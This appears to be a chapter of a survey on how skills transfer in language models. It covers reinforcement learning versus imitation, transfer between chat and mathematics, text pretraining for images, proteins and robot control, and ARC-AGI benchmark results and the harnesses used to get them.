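Huan and colleagues traced part of the damage to the model's choice of words. When they asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model's reply contained 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 in the reinforcement-learning model's reply. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which are common in long mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens text that the model already produces, so the model tends to change less. Training settings may also have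 contributed to the difference, because the imitation runs used a learning rate 50 times as high.

### Conversation and mathematics

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at conversation. There is no correct answer to check, so they train a second network, called a reward model, on people's preferences between responses and use its scores as the reward. A model trained this way differs from one trained on mathematics in both the prompts and the reward, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of each. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

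Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts and took about three hours on eight processors. Some runs used competition mathematics, others questions from many subjects, and others open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model that had no access to the correct answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure conversational skill, with another language model as the judge.

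| Training | MATH500 | AIME, 2024–2026 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but produced only about 60% as much gain on the harder AIME problems. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on mathematics with checked answers produced 45% of the chat run's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Switching from checked answers to the reward model made little difference on mathematics prompts, but on questions from many subjects it added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval, presumably because answers to those questions can differ more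 in quality.

The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3.8 Flash, used in place of the original judge, gave much lower scores but still ranked the model trained on chat higher. Training on half mathematics and half chat, with the reward model scoring both, gave 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval, so developers can get most of both benefits at once.

The chat run may also have rewarded correct reasoning, so it would be too strong to conclude that conversation teaches mathematics. The chat requests covered many subjects, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may score responses higher when their reasoning is correct.

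Skills transfer unevenly, even between subjects with checkable answers. Yuxuan Zhu, Rohan Alur and Daniel Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, programming, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. They then tested each model on the other three subjects. Scores improved in nine of the twelve combinations. Training on mathematics improved scores in all the other subjects and produced the largest gain, 25.9 points on general reasoning. Mathematics scores benefited least from training on other subjects, and training on SQL lowered them by 4.0 points.

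These figures are changes in the minimum accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence. With 4,096 test problems and 64 answers to each, that minimum is about 2.4 points below measured accuracy. This margin hardly matters for a gain of 25.9 points, but it could account for much of a 4-point loss. Even so, a single figure for how much reasoning transfers would hide that transfer depends on which subject comes first.

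### Adding ability or drawing it out

When training on 5,000 chat requests improves a model's mathematics, the model may have learned to reason better, or the training may have made it use mathematics it had already learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than their pretrained versions when k was small, but lower when k was large. The pretrained models also already produced the trained models' lines of reasoning some of the time.

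Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, for an average of 16%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so its average rises to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only the first. In this example, training makes the model more reliable on a single attempt but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

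Large values of k also favour lucky guesses. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in the AIME, 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so the pretrained model trivially contains every correct proof. If a model would need a billion attempts to find a proof before further training, and finds it on the first attempt afterwards, it makes little practical difference that the pretrained model could already produce it.

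Other teams have disputed the finding. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim for training that presents problems in a planned order. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models beat the pretrained one on AIME problems for every number of attempts k up to 32. This is some evidence against a narrowing, but the pretrained model may catch up with more attempts.

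Several of their other results fit the idea that training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. After training on only about 1,000 chat requests, the 4-billion-parameter model had made more than half of its eventual gain on MATH500 and all of its gain in programming. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.9 on HumanEval before training, well below the smaller model's 58.5, and 90.2 after training on chat. It seems unlikely that it learned to program from those conversations. However, better formatting explains little of the gain on MATH500. Answers with sound reasoning in the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%.

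Zhu, Alur and Kang compressed what their models had gained from reinforcement learning into fewer than 8,000 bits, about one kilobyte, and kept 84 to 97% of the original trained models' accuracy. A kilobyte holds less than a page of text, which is too little for much new mathematics, so nearly all of the knowledge must come from pretraining. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as new capabilities, and a small change can have a large effect. For example, a habit of checking each step takes few words to describe, but a model that acquires it may solve problems it used to get wrong.

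If training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, its broad benefits are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. Mathematics and chat may both teach a pretrained model to answer the question and finish its reasoning. This helps with nearly every task, but a model can learn it only once, so later gains would depend more on pretraining or on practice in each subject. In the earlier formula for returns from reinforcement learning, pretraining would largely set A, the ceiling. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model can raise this ceiling, because the stronger model's solutions may contain reasoning that the weaker one would not have produced.

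The controlled experiments used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and short training runs of 15 to 200 rounds of updates. Nearly all the models were Qwen models, which may already contain an unusual amount of mathematics that further training can draw out. Huang and colleagues had suspected that some earlier Qwen models were trained on test questions. Yin and colleagues also left out long reasoning and tasks that take an agent many steps. Much longer reinforcement learning, on problems that the pretrained model almost never solves, could build skills that a few hours of training cannot. Forecasts for the largest models depend on that longer kind of training.

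## Does what is learned from text help with images, other data and robots?

The experiments on mathematics, code and conversation compared one kind of text with another. Images, proteins and robot movements are a harder test, because a model trained only on text has never processed them. Developers nevertheless use language models as the base for systems that describe pictures and for many systems that control robots. If much of these systems' skill comes from text, progress in language models is a reason to expect progress in robotics too.

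### Text models on other kinds of data

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, reused the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They froze its attention and feed-forward layers, which do nearly all the computation, and trained only new input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling parameters. When the inputs were small photographs, the trained parameters made up 0.086% of the network.

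In one test, ListOps, the network had to work out nested operations on digits, such as the largest of 4, 3 and the smaller of 2 and 3. In another, CIFAR-10, it sorted photographs into ten classes after receiving each one as a series of squares, 4 pixels on a side. A harder version supplied 1,024 grey pixels one at a time. A fourth test asked for a protein's type of fold, out of 1,195, given its sequence of amino acids. The researchers then repeated the tests with other frozen networks (accuracy in percent):

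| Frozen network | ListOps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, random parameters | 16.8 | 34.4 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Transformer, random parameters | 34.3 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |
| Transformer trained on text | 38.4 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Transformer trained on images | 37.4 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |

Training on text helped on all four tests, but the transformer design usually helped more, even with random parameters. On CIFAR-10, replacing the recurrent network with a transformer with random parameters raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and training the transformer on text added another 6.5. Part of the 27-point gain came from features that a recurrent network can also have, since an improved recurrent network reached 43.5%.

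Training on images helped more with photographs than training on text did, but less with proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins are more like language, because both are sequences of discrete units with something like a grammar. This explanation is a guess based on a single test, and the best of these networks got 87% of the answers wrong on it.

They also reported that the frozen text model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on each task. On CIFAR-10, for example, the frozen model scored 72.1% and the fully trained one scored 70.3%. But the frozen model had 36 layers and the fully trained one had only 3, because larger networks were hard to train on so few photographs.

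Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, showed that the difficulty came largely from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 for nearly every task. Fully trained transformers do much worse at rates only a little above that, while frozen ones tolerate them. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best for each network using separate validation data, and averaged three runs. They also fixed a fault in the ListOps software, which had cut problems off at 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, making the long problems impossible to solve. All the networks below had 12 layers:

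| Network | ListOps | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random parameters | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained, random start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained, text start | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With suitable learning rates, training the whole network beat freezing it on every test. Starting from a text model still gave a clear advantage on the pixel-by-pixel photographs: 5.8 points by these figures, or 4.8 according to the paper's text. Starting from a text model made almost no difference on digits and none on ListOps or ordinary CIFAR-10.

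The text model may have gained its advantage because reading text had taught it to relate distant items in a long sequence. Knowing what cats and lorries look like probably does not explain the advantage, since the two CIFAR-10 tests use the same photographs. However, the text model had no advantage on ListOps problems, which are also long, and in Yuan and Søgaard's experiments GPT-2 learned Othello more slowly after training on English. Text pretraining therefore sometimes helps with unrelated data, but these results give no way to predict which data it will help with.

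Methods have transferred much more dependably. Lu and colleagues point out that transformers were already the basis of large models of images and proteins by 2021. The Vision Transformer, which supplied the image-trained layers in their comparison, uses a design from language research, but its parameters were trained on labelled photographs. A technique invented for language can spread this way to any field with enough data of its own. It helps much less in fields where data are scarce. Robotics is the main example, because somebody usually has to operate a robot to record each movement.

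### What text teaches about pictures

Text contains a lot of information about how things look. Models trained only on text can write programs that draw scenes, and researchers have used such drawings to pretrain networks that then recognised real photographs. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *Learning to See Before Seeing* and ask which kinds of text prepare a model for pictures.

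To answer this, they built vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors. A small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can process alongside the words of a question. In most runs, they pretrained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 30 billion tokens, varying only the kind of text. They trained the connecting network on a million captioned images, then fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of them with images. They tested each system on 16 sets of questions, divided into four groups: general scenes, knowledge (such as science diagrams), reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting and judging depth. The project took more than 100 controlled runs and 500,000 hours of processor time.

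Another language model labelled passages by whether they involved reasoning (in code, mathematics or science) and whether they described the visible world. Scores rose as the share of reasoning text increased, up to 75% of the mixture. A little text about the visible world also helped, but adding more soon made hardly any difference.

Computer code prepares a model for pictures better than descriptions of pictures do, which makes sense because many questions about a picture come down to counting, comparing or calculating once the encoder has supplied what is in it. With each of the three encoders the researchers tried, more reasoning text improved scores on the groups of questions that need the most reasoning. The effect on perception, such as reading a sign or noticing a small object, varied between encoders. Perception scores fell most when the researchers removed perception examples from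 the visual fine-tuning.

Many of these differences are small, though. The paper lists 30 mixtures with different shares of reasoning and visual text, and their average scores all lie between 30.7% and 32.7%. The best mixture, with 60% reasoning and 15% visual text, beat one with 70% and 15% by 0.1 points. Han and colleagues used the same random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) for every run, so we can't tell how much a score would vary if they repeated a run on the same text. The consistent trend across mixtures and encoders is better evidence than the order of neighbouring mixtures.

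To test their advice on a larger scale, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with a mixture chosen for language tasks and the other with more reasoning text. The second model did better overall on pictures (38.6% against 37.3%). Its gains were 2.7 points on general scenes and 2.1 on text and charts, but only 0.7 on knowledge and 0.3 on vision-centric questions. If reasoning text mainly improved visual reasoning, one would expect the reverse. The second model was also better at predicting text (perplexity 7.5 against 8.7), so it may simply have been a better language model.

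To test the quality of the reasoning separately, Han and colleagues asked models to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code in the pretraining text rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and their average length rose from about 8 words to 53. The improvement supports some transfer from code to visual reasoning, but more than 90% of the explanations were still unsound. The researchers acknowledge that the greater length may also reflect a style learned from code.

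Han and colleagues' data also bear on the general factor found in tables of benchmark scores. Across 105 models of the same size, scores on general scenes correlated at 0.37 with scores on text and charts, and scores on knowledge correlated at 0.33 with vision-centric scores. Scores in one pair had correlations close to zero or slightly negative with scores in the other. Epoch AI found much closer agreement between categories of benchmark, though it compared public models, which differ greatly in size and age. Noise would weaken the correlations in Han and colleagues' data, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat visual ability as a single skill that improves along with language.

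### Do text and image models converge?

Han and colleagues connect their findings with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models learn from more varied data and tasks, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. On this view, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one object, and a powerful enough model could work out the object from either.

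To test for convergence, researchers give a set of images to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each image, they find the 20 others that the image model represents most similarly, and do the same for its caption in the language model. The alignment score is the average overlap between the two lists:

alignment = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / 20

Here n is the number of image-caption pairs, Aᵢ is the set of the 20 nearest neighbours of image i, and Bᵢ is the set for its caption. If a photograph of a heron and its caption share 5 neighbours, that pair contributes 0.25. With 1,000 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 0.02 by chance.

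Han and colleagues compared their language models with three image models in this way. Alignment generally rose with the share of reasoning text, peaked at 75%, and fell when all the text was reasoning text. They suggest that code and mathematics, like images, are highly structured, with parts that make up wholes, but that a model also needs ordinary vocabulary to connect this structure with things people see.

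That is weak support for a shared model of reality. The captions describe the images, so any two models that represent much of what the captions mention should agree to some extent about which pairs are similar. The agreement also doesn't extend to details the captions omit. "A heron by a lake" fits thousands of photographs in which the bird stands at different distances and angles, and no language model can recover those details from the caption. A robot needs this kind of detail to reach for a cup. Finally, a score based on nearest neighbours compares only what the models treat as similar. Two models could agree on that and both lack a correct account of how things work, just as transformers predicted taxi routes in Manhattan well without having a coherent map.

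### Robots built on language models

Google DeepMind's RT-2, introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to give a robot the knowledge in web text and images. Its developers divided robot movements into discrete steps, represented them as tokens, and fine-tuned vision-language models on a mixture of robot recordings and ordinary image-and-text data to predict these tokens (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, *From Intention to Execution*, 2025). The result was a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" and outputs movements. Many later systems attach a separate network that produces continuous movements instead of tokens.

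In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) from Tsinghua University and Alibaba tested how much the choice of vision-language model matters for robot control. They turned nine models into robot controllers in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters and fine-tuning all the parameters on robot data. Each controller received one camera image at a time and no information about the position of its own arm. They tested the controllers in three simulators. In Calvin, a controller attempts five tasks in a row, and its score is the average number it completes. In SimplerEnv, it learns from recordings of real robots and then attempts four tasks in simulation. The part of Libero that they used has ten longer tasks. Scores in SimplerEnv and Libero are the percentage of attempts that succeed.

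Robot controllers performed much better when they started from a pretrained model. On Calvin, a controller based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5VL completed 3.86 tasks on average, compared with 1.38 for the same network starting from random parameters. On SimplerEnv, the pretrained version succeeded 48% of the time and the randomly initialized one 16%. Two other models showed gaps of similar size.

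Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining is essential, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from language. The random networks lacked the pretrained networks' training on images as well as text. The researchers also trained the random networks with settings they had chosen for pretrained ones, including the learning rate. Rothermel and colleagues had found a similar mistake five years earlier, so better settings might narrow the gap, though they probably wouldn't close one this large.

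Better vision-language models did not reliably make better controllers. The researchers compared each model's general ability, based mainly on its published scores in question answering, with its performance in the simulators. The correlation was 0.84 for Calvin, −0.36 for SimplerEnv and −0.19 for Libero. Results for five of the nine models show how much the ranking changed:

| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin, tasks out of 5 | SimplerEnv, % | Libero, % |
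|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

The paper's text says that KosMos-2, the smallest model and one of the oldest, came first on both SimplerEnv and Libero, but the paper's table shows Qwen3VL-2B slightly ahead on Libero. KosMos-2's lead on SimplerEnv comes from one task, stacking cubes, at which it succeeded 29% of the time and the Qwen models never succeeded.

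General ability appears to have predicted control in one simulator, but the negative correlations in the other two tests, SimplerEnv and Libero, are too uncertain to establish any relation. With nine models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.4 for SimplerEnv and from about −0.8 to 0.5 for Libero. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 attempts, so chance can move it by about 10 points in either direction. The researchers also had to estimate the general ability of the PaliGemma and KosMos models from a few specialised tests and then reduce those estimates.

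Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models on questions about robots and space before training them as controllers. One set asked models to point to a location, and another asked about distances and sizes. The models improved by about 20% on pointing and 60% on a set built from real robot recordings, but none became a better controller. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on Calvin fell slightly, from 3.86 tasks to between 3.76 and 3.85, depending on which questions it had been trained on. Answering questions about a robot's movements is evidently a different skill from producing them.

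The largest effects came from the image encoder. Zhang and colleagues froze parts of three models during robot training and measured the average number of Calvin tasks completed:

| Starting model | Everything trained | Image encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen | Everything trained from random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 3.85 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 3.87 | 1.77 |
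| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 0.50 | 3.49 | 1.13 |

PaliGemma-1 with its pretrained image encoder frozen did worse than the same network trained entirely from random parameters. The researchers infer that vision, not language, holds these controllers back. But freezing the word embeddings is weak evidence about how much the language model contributes, because the embeddings are only the table that gives each token its first vector, and all the language model's other layers were still learning.

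The encoders had learned mostly from real photographs, so the trouble might have been that simulators look artificial. To check this, the researchers first trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict movements from recordings of real robots, then froze the encoder and built controllers from the model. Training only the language model on the recordings barely changed success on SimplerEnv, from 27.6% to 28.0%. Training the encoder on them too raised it to 45.7%. So the encoder seems to have lacked information about movement that training on photographs and captions does not provide.

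### Do robots follow their instructions?

A controller can complete a task without using the instruction. If every recording that shows a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a controller can learn to open cabinets on sight. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with a standard result from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the camera image. The left-hand side, I, is the information that the instruction and action share beyond what the image gives. The right-hand side, H, is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. If four instructions are equally likely given the image, H is 2 bits. If only one is possible, H is zero, and the controller can fit its training data without using the instruction.

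Lian and colleagues tested this by training controllers without instructions. On 24 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, these controllers succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for controllers that received instructions. The results were also fairly close on three parts of Libero: 90.2% without instructions and 97.8% with them, 99.6% and 98.8%, and 86.0% and 92.0%. In the fourth part, Libero Goal, the same scene can call for different tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. There, the controllers succeeded only 9.8% of the time without instructions, compared with 97.4% with them.

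The researchers take this as a sign that standard controllers ignore language. It is stronger evidence that a controller can pass most of the tests without understanding any language. The standard controller must have used its instructions on Libero Goal, since it could hardly have scored 97.4% otherwise. But a high score on the other tests doesn't show that a robot has gained any understanding of language from its text training.

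LangForce trains a robot controller by rewarding actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it would be from the scene alone. This raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The researchers also tested it on a real robot arm that had to put coloured blocks in a box. With one block of a familiar colour, the arm succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts, compared with 21 for the standard method. With a block of a colour missing from its training, it succeeded in 9 of 30, compared with 2. The arm therefore still failed most of the time with an unfamiliar colour, even though any language model has learned the word for that colour.

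Fang and colleagues measured whether robot controllers moved toward the right object separately from whether they completed the task. They extended SimplerEnv to 50 tasks with unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and distracting items. They counted a controller's "intention" as correct if its gripper came close to the correct object at any point. The best controller, a version of the π0 model, met this standard in 89.5% of attempts but completed only 48.9% of the tasks. Another model, Magma, met it in 85.4% of attempts and completed 21.6% of the tasks.

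The gap between intention and success suggests that knowledge from text and images helps a robot choose an object more than it helps the robot handle one. But high intention scores are less impressive when a scene contains only two objects. When the task needed common sense and the scene included distracting objects, the best controller's intention score fell to 55.0%. When asked for orange juice with an orange nearby, all the controllers often moved the wrong object.

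Rewording instructions also lowered performance. Less common verbs cut the intention score of one model, SpatialVLA, from 100% to 52.1%. When instructions added something the robot should not do, the best controller's success rate fell from 63.2% to 39.2%. Yet when Fang and colleagues questioned PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, before any action training, it showed considerable understanding of such instructions. They infer that learning to act erodes the model's knowledge of language. They did not ask the trained controller the same questions, so it may have kept some of that knowledge without using it to move. Lian and colleagues give more direct evidence of erosion. After standard robot training, their model answered a mathematics problem with repetitive gibberish, while the one trained with LangForce solved it. This is a single example, but they report a similar loss in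 plain conversation.

More robot data did not prevent these failures. The best π0 controller started from PaliGemma and trained on one collection of recordings. Another version, which had first trained on a much larger collection from many robots, completed only 30.4% of the tasks.

Changing what the robot learns to predict may help more. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters. With the same total number of training samples, the model learned to predict movements from half of them, as usual, and from the other half it learned to predict an image encoder's vectors for the scene a few moments later. On all of Libero, success rose from 96.5% with movement training alone to between 97.3% and 98.2%, depending on the encoder. On four tasks with real robots, such as putting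 objects in a basket, all three versions that predicted future scenes scored higher than the one trained only on movements, with 20 attempts per task.

The versions that predicted future scenes had an extra image encoder, which might explain some of the gain. On the simulated tests, Shen and colleagues therefore compared each version with a control that had the same encoder but trained only on movements. On Calvin, one version that used three-quarters of its samples for future scenes completed 4.52 tasks on average, compared with 4.09 for its control. On Libero, every version that predicted future scenes did worse than its control at the same proportion, so the best balance depends on the tasks.

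The real-robot tests were small and covered simple handling of objects on a table. They are still a useful example of how learning to predict what comes next, a method from language modelling, can improve robots when developers apply it to what the robot sees. The improvement came from making more use of the robot recordings, without further training on text.

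## Can language-based systems solve problems unlike their training data?

Robot controllers did much worse with colours and verbs that were missing from their training data. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test how systems handle such unfamiliar cases, because a system may score highly on familiar ones using only stored patterns. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

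### From grids to games

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output. The solver has to find the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. In one public puzzle, the inputs are 3×3 grids and the outputs are 9×9. Wherever the small grid has a coloured square, the large one has a copy of the whole small grid, and it is blank everywhere else. If the new input has red squares in its four corners, the answer has a copy of that pattern in each of its own four corners. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in each puzzle, and people take about 300 seconds.

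The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches did no better until 2024. That year, a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which trains a model further on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress. Models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so making pretrained models larger had not been enough to solve it.

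Chollet's assessment has changed with the results. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). By 2026 his foundation credited reasoning models with some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% in May 2025 to a verified 92.5% in July 2026, and OpenAI's table lists 95.0%.

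ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64×64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player is not told the controls or the aim. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and anything close to an existing game. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

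ARC-AGI-3 gives a model credit for using few actions. The score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model used, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the third, and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that these scores can't be compared with those on earlier versions of the benchmark.

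The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports that the top score then rose to 1.5% with Opus 4.8 and 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%.

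### What the harness adds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise older parts of a long conversation. OpenAI calls this summarising compaction.

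| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
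| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

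Neither setting contains any information about the games, and both only give the model back what it has already seen or worked out, so the ability to infer the rules must come from the model. Using those rules over hundreds of moves depends on memory, which the harness supplies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so a better record of past play may account for most of the gain at that setting. Testing the two memory features separately would settle this, but ARC Prize didn't do so.

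A harness can also contain the solution. Researchers from Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different one the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the ability in the first case came from the people who wrote the strategy. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet makes a similar distinction. He rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

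Software makers have since announced near-perfect scores for other models. Strands Agents, for example, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. Such scores mean little unless they come from the private games. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

Trial and error probably doesn't explain Astra's score. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a game in the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, where the number of actions served only to break ties. The released version stops a model after five times the human number of actions on a level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

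The model may still search for solutions as it reasons, because reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, added combat rules and a model of the moving guards, and compared the program's predictions with what happened. Astra wrote the search code itself, so the search is part of its own ability, though it also relied on a tool that the human testers lacked.

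Astra is also efficient only in the number of actions it takes. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted. The action count starts at the first move, so it omits everything Astra learned beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

### Practice on similar puzzles

The model might already have trained on many puzzles similar to those in the test. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, have it attempt them, check the answers automatically, and train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, few of the test's puzzles would be truly unfamiliar to the model, even if none had leaked into its training data.

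ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. So ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, though this doesn't show how much they raised its score.

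Task-specific training can make up for a model's small size. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with only 4 billion parameters that it had trained on artificial puzzles. The model beat far larger and more expensive ones.

Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the full version of ARC-AGI-3 came out. ARC Prize attributes the jump in its score to better logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a second test whose results count against that explanation. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on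 a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

This pattern is consistent with practice on similar games, as Ning says, but it can't establish what Anthropic trained on. Part of the contrast may come from how ARC-AGI-3 is scored. A model that goes from taking four times as many actions as humans to taking twice as many raises its score from 6% to 25%, so a moderate improvement can look much larger.

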